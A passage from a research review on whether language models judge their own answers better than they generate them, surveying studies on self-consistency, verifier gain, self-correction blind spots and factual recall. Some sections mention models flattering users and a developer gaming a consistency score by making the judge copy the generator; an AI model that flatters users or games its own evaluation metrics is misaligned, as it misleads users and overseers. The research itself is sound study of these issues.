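*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether models that agree with themselves more are more reliable, using ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It builds on *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), which found that GPT-4o could explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, write a verse that did not follow it, and then recognise that the verse did not rhyme. The earlier study asked models to produce either an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it. On its scale, where 0 is perfect coherence and 1 is chance, models scored between 0.02 and 0.64.

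Mancoridis and Hitzig used twelve tests covering 491 concepts. In each, the model identifies a concept behind a benchmark question, writes something that relies on the concept, and then answers a related question about what it wrote. For example, it might write a correct answer with flawed reasoning and then say whether the reasoning is flawed. On the adjusted scores, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 on recognising their own valid examples as valid, but −0.08 on recognising their own deliberately incomplete reasoning as incomplete.

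Some low scores may reflect strict judging more than a poor grasp of concepts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 39 per cent of its own examples when it had tried to list attributes that applied to them. But when it had deliberately included an attribute that did not apply, it detected the mismatch every time.

The tests also have a loophole that Li and colleagues had closed. Ten of the twelve tests ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and the consistent verdict is "yes" in all ten. Even when the model has deliberately written a bad example, it is asked whether the text is "an invalid example" of the concept. A model that always said yes would therefore score a perfect 1 on all ten, since the adjustment for chance only corrects for random guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

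Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with medical safety, using an existing dataset of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that language models made in medical conversations. In one, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness, and the model focuses on anxiety and mentions emergency care only in case certain symptoms appear. After controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. The estimated coefficient was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25 per cent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

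The "consistency dilemma" is that developers want consistent models, which are easier to use in systems that check their own work, but the more consistent models made more mistakes. The evidence for this link is fairly weak because it comes from differences between at most ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept (0.147, p = 0.66), so a developer could not use consistency to find a model's weak spots.

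The link also depends heavily on the test with incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). Thoroughness might explain the link, and the study does not rule this out. A thorough model might include a key step even when the prompt tells it to leave one out. As judge, it would then correctly rate the reasoning as complete, and the test would count this as inconsistent. The same thoroughness could make the model less likely to omit safety warnings when talking to a patient. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether models followed the formatting instructions for their answers, but not whether the reasoning was really incomplete.

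The weaker claim, that a consistent model is not necessarily a reliable one, has much better support. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 many versions of the same financial questions, for example with the options reordered. They measured whether a model's answer stayed the same, not whether its judge approved of it. About 34 per cent of answers were wrong when they varied a lot, compared with about 6 per cent when they were stable. But nearly 90 per cent of cases were stable, so these still accounted for 60 per cent of all errors, which a filter based on stability would have missed. In most of these errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

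Consistency is still useful. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for it directly, because some faults appear only when we compare several answers. For example, a model that flatters users may give each one a reasonable-looking reply, and we can see the problem only when it tells users with opposite opinions that they are right. But they also say that developers generally need to combine consistency with an ordinary training objective, such as matching known answers, because a model could otherwise be consistent in a trivial way, for instance by giving the same reply to everything.

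### What disagreement can reveal about standards

Suppose two models each agree with themselves 76 per cent of the time. One model's judge rejects answers more or less at random, while the other's rejects nearly every answer that tells users what they want to hear and accepts the rest. Only the second judge looks like it might be applying a standard. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two, so to find a standard, an experimenter has to look at which answers the judge rejects and whether they have something in common.

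The noble-gas example shows that even a systematic disagreement may not involve a separate standard. The generator is ten times as likely to say hydrogen as oganesson, while the judge gives oganesson a much higher score. If a developer trained the model on those scores using the reweighting rule from the previous section, with β = 1, oganesson would become fifty times as likely as hydrogen. A pure echo could never reverse the order. But in the ideal agent, both roles draw on the same beliefs about which gases are noble, and the generator is just more likely to produce common words. The independence test should therefore check whether corrected scores, as well as raw ones, predict the judge's verdicts.

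If the correction uses a prompt that asks for an incorrect answer, the model already has to judge which answers are incorrect to respond well. A close match with the judge might then show only that two ways of asking for a judgement agree. The correction that takes less compute avoids this problem because it uses only the answer's probability when no question is given.

Very high agreement would be more informative than disagreement. If the generator's scores almost perfectly predicted the judge's scores for every candidate answer, a separate standard could have little effect on those questions. The measured correlations are much lower. Even a correlation of 50 leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the judge's scores unexplained. A standard could account for some of it, but so could noise, mistakes, sensitivity to wording and the missing r. As the example of Dana showed, high agreement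 about answers would not be evidence of what the model does when it has to act.

A consistency score also doesn't show which role should change. Pres and colleagues distinguish between training a model's descriptions of itself to fit its behaviour and training its behaviour to fit its descriptions. Both increase consistency, but only changing the behaviour could let the model's judgements influence what it does. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues got higher correlations by training the judge to follow the generator than by doing the reverse, so a developer who cared only about the score would choose to make the judge copy the generator.

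## Measuring whether a model judges better than it generates

Researchers with an answer key can go beyond counting how often a model's roles as generator and judge agree, and test whether its verdicts would help someone choose among its answers. Song and colleagues formalized this question in December 2024.

### What the verdicts add

Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that a generator f writes. With an answer key, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so J(f) is just accuracy. A judge g scores each answer, and a rule turns the score into a weight. The simplest rule keeps answers that score above a threshold and drops the rest, while the exponential rule described earlier changes their probabilities more gradually. The generation–verification gap is

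gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's verdicts) − J(f).

For self-judging, f and g are the same model. Suppose it writes ten answers to a question and four are right. As judge, it accepts three of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and the gap is 0.20. Here are two worse judges of the same ten answers:

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 4) | Wrong answers accepted (of 6) | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
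|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Useless | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.25 |

The useless judge rejects five answers, but it accepts half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information about which are right. The harmful judge accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share t of the right answers and a share u of the wrong ones,

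gap = p(1 − p)(t − u) / (pt + (1 − p)u).

The gap is therefore positive whenever t is larger than u, which is not the same as the judge being accurate. If a generator is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate and has a gap of zero. For the same generator, a judge that rejects every wrong answer and nine-tenths of the right ones is only 19 per cent accurate, but its gap is positive because everything it accepts is right.

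The relative gap is the gap divided by the largest possible gain. The helpful judge gained 0.20 out of a possible 0.60, so its relative gap is 0.33. The ratio makes it easier to compare strong generators with weak ones, since a generator that is already right 99 per cent of the time can't gain more than 0.01, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues calculate the ratio for each question and then average the results.

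### The first measurements across model sizes

Song and colleagues tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, because post-training would have made the results harder to interpret. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. They compared several ways of judging, including the probability of the word "Correct", a score given after written reasoning, and a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

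On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the gaps were mostly a few percentage points. Qwen-1.5 72B was right 74.6 per cent of the time, and filtering its answers by its own reasoned yes-or-no verdicts added 3.6 points. Song and colleagues report that the smallest models could not improve themselves in this way. Their figures for Qwen-1.5 0.5B fit this, but Qwen-2 0.5B gained 4.6 points when they kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct" for each question. When they applied one fixed cut-off to the same probabilities for all questions, its accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Whether a model's gap is positive or negative can therefore depend on how the experimenter uses its verdicts.

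Song and colleagues also found that the relative gap grew with the computation used to train the model, at least for some kinds of verdict. With reasoned scores, it rose from about zero in the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15 per cent in the largest. They call the growth monotonic, though in their detailed results the 7B model did slightly worse than the 4B model. The absolute gap showed no clear trend, and neither did the relative gap in two of the three post-trained families they checked.

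Trivia questions produced almost no gap. Qwen-2 72B answered 41 per cent of them correctly, and using its own verdicts raised this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, because checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it. However, Davidson and colleagues have since traced how a gap can arise on factual questions.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, since filling in a grid is harder than checking it for repeated digits. On four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right in 8.8 per cent of its attempts, and filtering raised this to 25.8 per cent. But Qwen-2 7B gained nothing, and even among the largest models, Llama-3.1 70B improved while Llama-3 70B got slightly worse, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a particular model to check.

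### Earlier results that seem to conflict

Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write answers, say whether an answer had flaws, and describe them. To put these abilities on one scale, they compared the quality of an ordinary answer with that of the one picked as the better of two, using either the model's yes-or-no verdicts or its written criticisms. People or a program decided which criticisms were valid.

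Choosing answers by the yes-or-no verdicts gave better results than taking an ordinary answer in every task the models could do at all. Choosing by the written criticisms worked less well on summaries but better on addition. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to say what is wrong with it.

For summaries, however, the models had learned to spot flaws from human examples, so their standard for what counts as a flaw came from people. Saunders and colleagues also point out that a judge might recognise a labeller's writing style and associate it with flawed summaries. It could then choose the better summary without detecting the flaw in the other one.

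*The Generative AI Paradox* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but it compares models with people. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. Accuracy at picking depended heavily on the alternatives. GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the alternatives were on a different subject, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

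This pattern is compatible with a positive generation–verification gap. Suppose people write a good answer 70 per cent of the time and pick one from a list 98 per cent of the time, while a model writes one 80 per cent of the time and picks one 90 per cent of the time. The model is better than people at writing and worse at picking, as the paradox requires, but it still picks better than it writes. That study also did not use lists of the model's own answers, which are the ones that matter in self-rewarding training.

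Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, more directly challenged the idea that models judge better than they generate. Each of 14 models wrote several answers to a question, saw them together, and chose the best. Jiang and colleagues compared this choice with a random pick from the same answers. Across four benchmarks, covering mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's choice had a statistically reliable advantage in only two cases. On trivia, Llama-2 7B scored 20.2 per cent when it chose, compared with 37.1 per cent for a random pick.

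They concluded that models are not reliably better at choosing among their answers than at writing them. But failing to find an advantage does not show that there is none. On GSM8K, choosing raised the accuracy of Llama-2 70B from 44.0 to 46.2 per cent, an increase that was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues used many more samples per question with the same model and benchmark and measured gains of 3.4 to 5.7 points, so the two studies' figures for this model are closer than their conclusions suggest.

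Jiang and colleagues also found that the strongest models judged slightly better than they generated on nearly every task, though GPT-4-turbo had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.6 per cent. The models chose better when the researchers replaced the wrong candidates with ones that were easier to rule out. The results therefore depend on which wrong answers a model tends to generate as well as on how well it can judge.

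### Better than one sample, worse than the best of eight

Jain's more recent study, *The Self-Verification Cliff*, compared the judge with one that always picks a right answer if there is one, a much higher standard than a random pick. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. At least one attempt was right on 47 problems (54.7 per cent), but when the model had to choose among its own attempts, it chose correctly on only 36 (41.9 per cent).

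Jain reports that the model recovered 36 per cent of its "sampling headroom". If this means the difference between an ordinary attempt and the best of eight, an ordinary attempt must have been right about 34.7 per cent of the time. In that case, the judge improved on an ordinary attempt by about 7 percentage points, which is a positive generation–verification gap, but fell almost 13 points short of a perfect judge.

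Any judge that is better than chance but makes mistakes can produce both results. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 25 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least one of eight is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90 per cent. Now suppose the judge is twice as likely to pick any given right attempt as any given wrong one. It will pick a right answer about 38 per cent of the time. This improves on the generator's 25 per cent, but someone who looked only at the 90 per cent might conclude that the judge could hardly judge at all.

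Drawing more samples makes this shortfall look worse even if the judge stays the same, because the chance that at least one answer is right keeps rising with the number of attempts. The shortfall is therefore less informative about the judge on its own than when it is reported with the accuracy of a single attempt.

Jain found a larger absolute shortfall in the stronger of two generators and concluded that the problem grows with capability, but two models are not much evidence for a trend. The shortfall also equals the headroom multiplied by the share that the judge fails to recover, so a generator with more headroom will have a larger shortfall even if its judge recovers the same share. Of the two models, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36 per cent of its headroom and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43 per cent.

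Jain also tried outside judges. A stronger model from another family improved the choice by 3.5 points, and a weaker one made it 2.3 points worse. With only 86 problems, these changes amount to three and two problems.

### Comparing the judge with a majority vote

A positive gap does not show that the judge has a standard the generator lacks, because an echo can also have a positive gap. In the Australian example, the echo's gap was about 0.18.

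A fairer baseline for detecting a separate standard in the judge is the answer that the generator gives most often, called a majority vote or self-consistency. This baseline depends only on the generator's probabilities and uses no verdicts. If the judge can't choose better than a majority vote, its gap is no evidence that its verdicts add information beyond those probabilities. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, discusses headroom as the difference between a majority vote and a perfect choice.

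Some models choose better among their own answers by judging them than by taking a majority vote. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5-mini each wrote eight answers and compared them in pairs on particular aspects. This worked best on harder benchmarks, such as a set of difficult competition problems and a chess test. On AIME, where the models were already more accurate, a majority vote remained competitive.

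These results are better evidence than a positive gap alone that verdicts can add something to the policy's probabilities. But the judge saw two finished answers side by side, and its prompt told it which aspects to consider. Determining whether the judge has a standard of its own would still require the matched-conditions and prompt tests.

The way a model gives its verdict affects the result. *$V_1$* (2026) also reports that comparing answers in pairs works better than scoring each one separately, possibly because a separate score has to mean the same thing each time. Song and colleagues found that 10 was the most common score on a 1-to-10 scale for every model whose scores they plotted. If a judge gives most answers full marks, its scores don't show which of those answers is best, but it may still prefer one when comparing two. A shortfall like the one Jain measured may therefore be partly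 due to the method of judging.

A judge can also choose well by solving the problem again and picking the candidate that matches its new answer. *Selecting or Solving?* separates the gain from solving again from the gain from seeing the candidates. The gain from seeing the candidates was largest for judges that were weak at solving the questions, so a large gain did not identify the strongest judges. When a model judges its own answers, solving the question again is close to drawing another sample from the policy. It may improve the choice, as an extra vote would, but it doesn't add a new standard for evaluating the answers.

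### Reasoning models judging their own answers

The growth with model size that Song and colleagues found does not seem to carry over to models trained to reason at length before answering. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, which is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all the answers, as in the worked example above.

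Unlike that example, verifier gain pools answers to many questions, which can make a judge look more useful than it is. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly and a hard one incorrectly. A judge that accepts every answer to the easy question and rejects every answer to the hard one would have a gain of 0.5 if each question had the same number of answers, but it could not improve the model's answer to either question. Saunders and colleagues compared answers to the same question partly to avoid this problem. Still, when Lu and colleagues let models redraw an answer up to ten times until the judge accepted one, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

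Older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained some benefit from judging their own answers, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained very little. These newer models were more useful for judging answers from other model families. Reasoning training raised Qwen3's accuracy at generating answers by 35.4 per cent on average, but it also made the model more likely to accept its own wrong answers.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older families. Such phrases don't prove that a model checked anything, but the pattern fits the explanation. The pattern also resembles the result of a matched-conditions test, and suggests that the older models gained from the extra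 checking rather than from a separate standard.

Stronger generators also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), judges rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the generator became stronger, and this held across several prompts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models that solve problems well but remain weak at verifying their own answers.

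Results on mathematical proofs suggest that the trouble lies partly in judging one's own work. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) gave models 300 tasks that required proofs in theoretical computer science. In the same larger system, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 54.0 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 55.0 per cent, and at least one of them succeeded on 72.3 per cent. One model then criticised the other's proof eight times. If it found the proof correct more than half the time, that proof was submitted. Otherwise, the critic's own proof was submitted. This method reached 71.0 per cent, four problems short of the 72.3 per cent that perfect choices would have achieved.

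The method relies on a finding in *TCS-BENCH* that models assess each other's proofs much better than their own. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4 per cent of cases, so asking again would seldom have revealed doubt. Criticism from the other model separated correct proofs from incorrect ones well, scoring 0.85 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. The method chooses between only two proofs per task, so its near-perfect results are not directly comparable with those in Jain's study, where the choice was among eight.

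Smaller models can also judge proofs well. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, scored 76.6 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7 per cent. Prompt wording mattered more than this difference between models, since one prompt reduced GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3 per cent.

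Balanced accuracy is above 50 per cent exactly when t, as defined above, is larger than u, so a judge with these scores would have a large positive gap on the proofs in the test. But a developer who wants to train a model on its own verdicts needs to measure t and u on that model's own answers. If the model readily accepts its own mistakes, u may be much higher on those answers, and training would reward some of the mistakes.

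### Judging language and producing it

The gap can also appear in how models use language. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models on pragmatics, the study of how context affects what people say and understand. They call the generator a speaker and the judge a listener. The first of three tasks used questions with a false assumption, like "How old is the current king of France?" The speaker should challenge the assumption, and the listener should recognise whether a reply has done so. The second task asked models to choose between words such as "a" and "the", or to judge a sentence that already contained one of them. The third dealt with logical conclusions.

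Many of the models judged better than they generated. Mistral-7B rejected false assumptions in only 2 per cent of its replies on one dataset, but classified 33 per cent of replies correctly. On word choice, Qwen-3-14B scored 42 per cent as a speaker and 98 per cent as a listener. Newer models sometimes generated better than they judged. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word, but judged correctly only 86 and 82 per cent of the time.

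Some of these differences come from the tests themselves. In the task about false assumptions, the prompt stated the false assumption for the listener, while the speaker had to notice it unaided. In the logic task, a listener could get half the answers right by guessing "true" or "false", but a speaker had to supply a suitable colour. Llama 8B scored 3 per cent as a speaker and 51 per cent as a listener, but guessing would have given it about the same listener score. Several models also failed to answer in the required format, which largely explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 5 per cent as a listener in the logic task.

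Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models that judged an item correctly also responded correctly to it. The link was often weak and varied between tasks. It was very strong for GPT-4o on one set of false assumptions, with 97.1 per cent of responses correct where the judgement was correct and 3.0 per cent where it was wrong. On the choice of words, the link was reversed, with 64.4 per cent correct where the judgement was correct and 100 per cent where it was wrong.

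Most models' tendency to write "a", even where "the" was required, could explain the reversed link. It meant they did well as speakers when "a" was right and badly when it was wrong. As listeners, they recognised nearly all the sentences that wrongly used "a", but were sometimes less reliable when "a" was correct. Different items were therefore easy for them as speakers and as listeners.

This comes closer to a judge following a rule that the generator does not, because the judge objects to one kind of mistake that the generator regularly makes. But the generator may also have learned the rule and fail to apply it. In earlier work, Sieker and Zarrieß suggested that models favour "a" partly because they repeat it from the prompt. If so, training on the listener's verdicts could correct this copying without changing the model's standard of good English.

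## Finding out what causes a gap

The matched-conditions test is meant to show whether a judge applies a different standard or judging is just easier. Even when the two roles would rank the answers the same way, at least five ordinary causes can produce a gap between them, and each needs its own check.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Checking an answer takes less computation than finding it | Make the answer easier to find, for example by leaving only one cell of a sudoku empty, and see whether the gap shrinks |
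| Recognising a fact takes less exposure than recalling it | Train the model further on the fact, or put it in the generator's prompt, and see whether the generator catches up |
| The judge sees a finished answer | Show the generator the same candidates and have it give one of them as its answer |
| The judge has more time to reason | Give both roles the same amount of reasoning |
| The format or wording of the verdict shifts the result | Ask for the verdict in several formats, and compare how the judge ranks the answers, not how often it says yes |

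In the third check, the generator should get the original question with the list of candidates, and then answer the question. If the prompt instead asks which candidate is better, the generator becomes a second judge, and its agreement with the first judge shows little.

Who appears to have written an answer can also affect how a model judges it, as much as what the answer says. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested models on the same errors in outside text and in their own output, and found that most missed errors in their own output that they could correct elsewhere. According to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), this "blind spot" averaged 64.5 per cent across fourteen open models, and adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent. The extra word probably triggered a check the models could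 already do, rather than giving them a new standard.

A judge may also be lenient towards its own mistakes without knowing that they are its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, separates this from general leniency. It hides which model wrote each answer and compares how readily a judge accepts its own wrong answers with how readily it accepts other models' wrong answers. Shared blind spots or a familiar style could still explain a difference.

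### Which gaps could involve standards

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre divide gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, which helps to narrow the search for a cause. In the first two kinds, the same standard applies to generating and judging. For example, the capital of France is Paris, and no row of a completed sudoku grid repeats a digit. A gap of either kind therefore concerns the skill or information needed to meet the standard. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a general reason to expect such gaps, hypothesizing that spotting an inconsistency takes much less capacity than planning and writing a long text. This hypothesis is about ability, so it would hold even for a model that used exactly the same criteria for a good answer when generating and judging.

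Of the three kinds of gap, only aesthetic gaps could involve a difference in standards, because there is no answer key for which of two essays is better. But most aesthetic gaps probably don't. A reader who admires Shakespeare but can't write like him has one standard and lacks the skill to meet it. The same seems true of the models Davidson and colleagues mention, which prefer a stronger model's text to their own but can't match it.

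A difference in standards is more plausible when the generator can easily write what the judge prefers but doesn't. Suppose a model prefers plain prose when judging, but writes ornate prose unless a user asks for plain prose. Lack of skill cannot explain that gap, though the wording of the judge's prompt still might.

Moral choices fit none of the three classes neatly, but their options are often equally easy to carry out. Typing "twenty-nine" into the hospital's form is no harder for Dana than typing "thirty-eight", so neither computation nor recall can explain why a model enters one figure and approves of the other. Reasoning time or wording could still explain it.

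### Facts that a model learns, forgets and replaces

Exposure, or how often a fact appears in a model's training data, seems to be the main cause of factual gaps. Nobody knows this frequency for real facts, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and used them to train two sizes of model from each of four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2). The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

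The models never saw a question during this training. Afterwards they had to name the cure (generation), and to accept the right cure and reject a wrong one (verification). They reasoned before answering in both tasks. The verification prompts asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, to offset any habit of agreeing. These controls partly rule out reasoning time and wording as causes. The study cannot separate the effect of exposure from the effect of seeing a candidate answer, because verification always supplies one.

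In the first phase, which taught the facts, every model learned to verify before it learned to generate. At some points verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, but Phi-4 Mini, the smallest Phi model, had a gap throughout. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model predicts its training text, would not have revealed any of this, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

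The second phase continued the training on about a thousand sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models and in those that had spent longer learning the facts. So a model acting as a judge can still recognise a fact that it used to be able to generate and no longer can.

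In the third phase, every training sentence gave a new answer in place of the old one, and the generator switched to it almost completely. The judge accepted the new answer but still accepted the old one, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. None of the training sentences stated that the old answer was false. For some of the invented facts, accepting both answers may not be a mistake, since a disease, for example, can have two cures.

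### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Outsiders cannot control what a commercial model is trained on, so Davidson and colleagues used facts that get very different amounts of media coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They found three stages that matched their experiments. Models could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage, could recognise but not recall those with more, and could do both for those with enough. S&P 500 values reached the last stage for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

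GPT 5.4 gave the right score for NBA games from around 2013 half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the right ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts only Alice's score about 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's 2.4 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.12). It accepts both about 10 per cent of the time and neither about 18 per cent. When it accepts exactly one score, that score is right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with half the time when the model is asked for the score directly.

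Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium did not improve its recall, which stayed at 45 per cent over the three kinds of fact. When judging statements, it accepted more of the true ones (90 per cent, up from 82) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61 per cent, down from 64), so it mainly became more likely to accept statements, whether true or false. Unequal amounts of reasoning are therefore a poor explanation for the gap between recalling and judging facts, at least facts of this kind.

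As in Sieker and Zarrieß's logic task, guessing helps the judge more than the generator, so raw comparisons of the two roles can be misleading. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, recalled none of the facts and judged 39 per cent of the statements correctly. Subtracting one score from the other gives a gap of 0.39, although random guessing would have been more accurate than Nano's judging. The study also defines a corrected score, which subtracts the accuracy of always giving the more likely verdict. Nano's corrected score for judging is −0.11.

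To look for a multi-verse state, Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart. Only one song can hold a given rank in a given week, so a model that accepts two is making a mistake. The models wrongly accepted the song that held the rank a week earlier or later more often than a random song from the top ten. But for Gemini 3 Flash, the effect was about as strong for later weeks as for earlier ones, which looks more like confusion between neighbouring facts than an old belief surviving an update. GPT 5.4 accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later ones, which fits the old-belief explanation better.

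### Why the gap on trivia almost disappeared

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues measured on trivia. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had met the facts in that test often enough to recall them as well as they recognised them. But the model in question answered only 41 per cent of the questions correctly, so this explanation holds only if it could hardly recognise the answers to the rest.

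Another explanation, which doesn't need that assumption, is that the candidates came from different sources. Alice supplied the right score, so the model only had to recognise it. In self-judging, the generator supplies the candidates. A model might be able to recall the answers to 40 questions out of 100, recognise but never recall the answers to another 20, and do neither for the remaining 40. If a user proposes the right answer each time, the judge can recognise 60 of them. If the judge has to choose among the generator's own answers, it finds a right one for only 40 questions, the same number the generator answered without help. The generation–verification gap is then zero, even though the judge can recognise answers that the generator can't recall.

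In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much the missing candidates can matter. They took about 1,700 hard questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and had three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each one a thousand times. For an average of 64 per cent of the questions, the reference answer never appeared. The models' default answers were right 21.2 per cent of the time. Choosing among the thousand answers with a classifier trained on the model's internal states raised this to 23.7 per cent. With the reference answer added wherever it was missing, the same classifier reached 32.0 per cent.

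Training on self-judgements would have the same limit. It can make an answer more likely only if the answer is among the candidates, so the model would not learn to produce answers that it can recognise but never generates, unless another source supplied them.

### A conjecture about older values

If a judge can still accept an old fact after the generator has dropped it, perhaps it can also still approve of behaviour that later training has removed. Suppose a developer trains a candid model to flatter its users, and the generator starts to flatter while the judge still rates candid replies highly. Training on the judge's verdicts would then pull the model back towards candour, so the model's "say" would reflect its earlier training.

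This is conjecture, since Davidson and colleagues tested facts and not values, and there are two reasons to doubt the comparison. Their new sentences never contradicted the old ones, whereas preference training marks one answer as worse, which might change the judge as well. Their judge also accepted both versions. If a judge approved equally of candour and flattery, its scores would not push training towards either, so the judge would be useful only if it kept its old ranking of the two.

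An experimenter could find out what causes a gap by reversing a model's preference through training on answers alone, then testing at intervals how the judge ranks the old and new behavior. Training a second copy on unrelated text would show how much the judge's ranking drifts without the reversal.

### Verdicts that get lost on the way out

Sometimes a model computes a good verdict but fails to express it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time.

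The model's probabilities were more informative than its answers. The log-odds of "YES" over "NO" were higher for the valid conclusion than for the invalid one in about 89 per cent of pairs, but they were always above zero, so the model answered yes every time. If a valid conclusion scores 3.6 and an invalid one 2.4, for instance, subtracting 2.9 from both makes the first positive and the second negative. Subtracting a single value of about this size from every score raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on types of argument that the researchers had not used to choose the value. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect, mostly by shifting the scores in the same way. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent, so reasoning did more than correct the bias towards yes.

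The wording of the prompt largely determines this bias. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the bias grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the ordering of the conclusions changed much less. This report defines a standard as a way of ranking, so a constant readiness to say yes is not a standard. It also has no effect under the reweighting rule introduced earlier, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which rescaling removes. A developer who trains on log-odds can therefore ignore such a bias, but yes-or-no verdicts from this model would give them nothing to train on.

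Villuri and colleagues also checked how much the verdict depended on the finished answer alone. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states) separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. When they removed the premises, another probe still scored 0.82. Much of what looked like checking an argument was probably a reaction to how plausible the conclusion sounded.

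They argue that most of the "hidden knowledge" reported in earlier work is already present in a model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues had reported a larger amount of knowledge that the outputs don't capture. They scored each list of candidate answers in three ways: by the generator's probability, by the judge's probability of "True", and by the internal classifier. For each method, they counted how often a right answer outscored a wrong one. The judge did better than the generator in every setting, and the classifier did better than the judge. The classifier's average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 40 per cent.

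One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. When generating, Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none. When judging, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a probability of 0.98. Only the classifier ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

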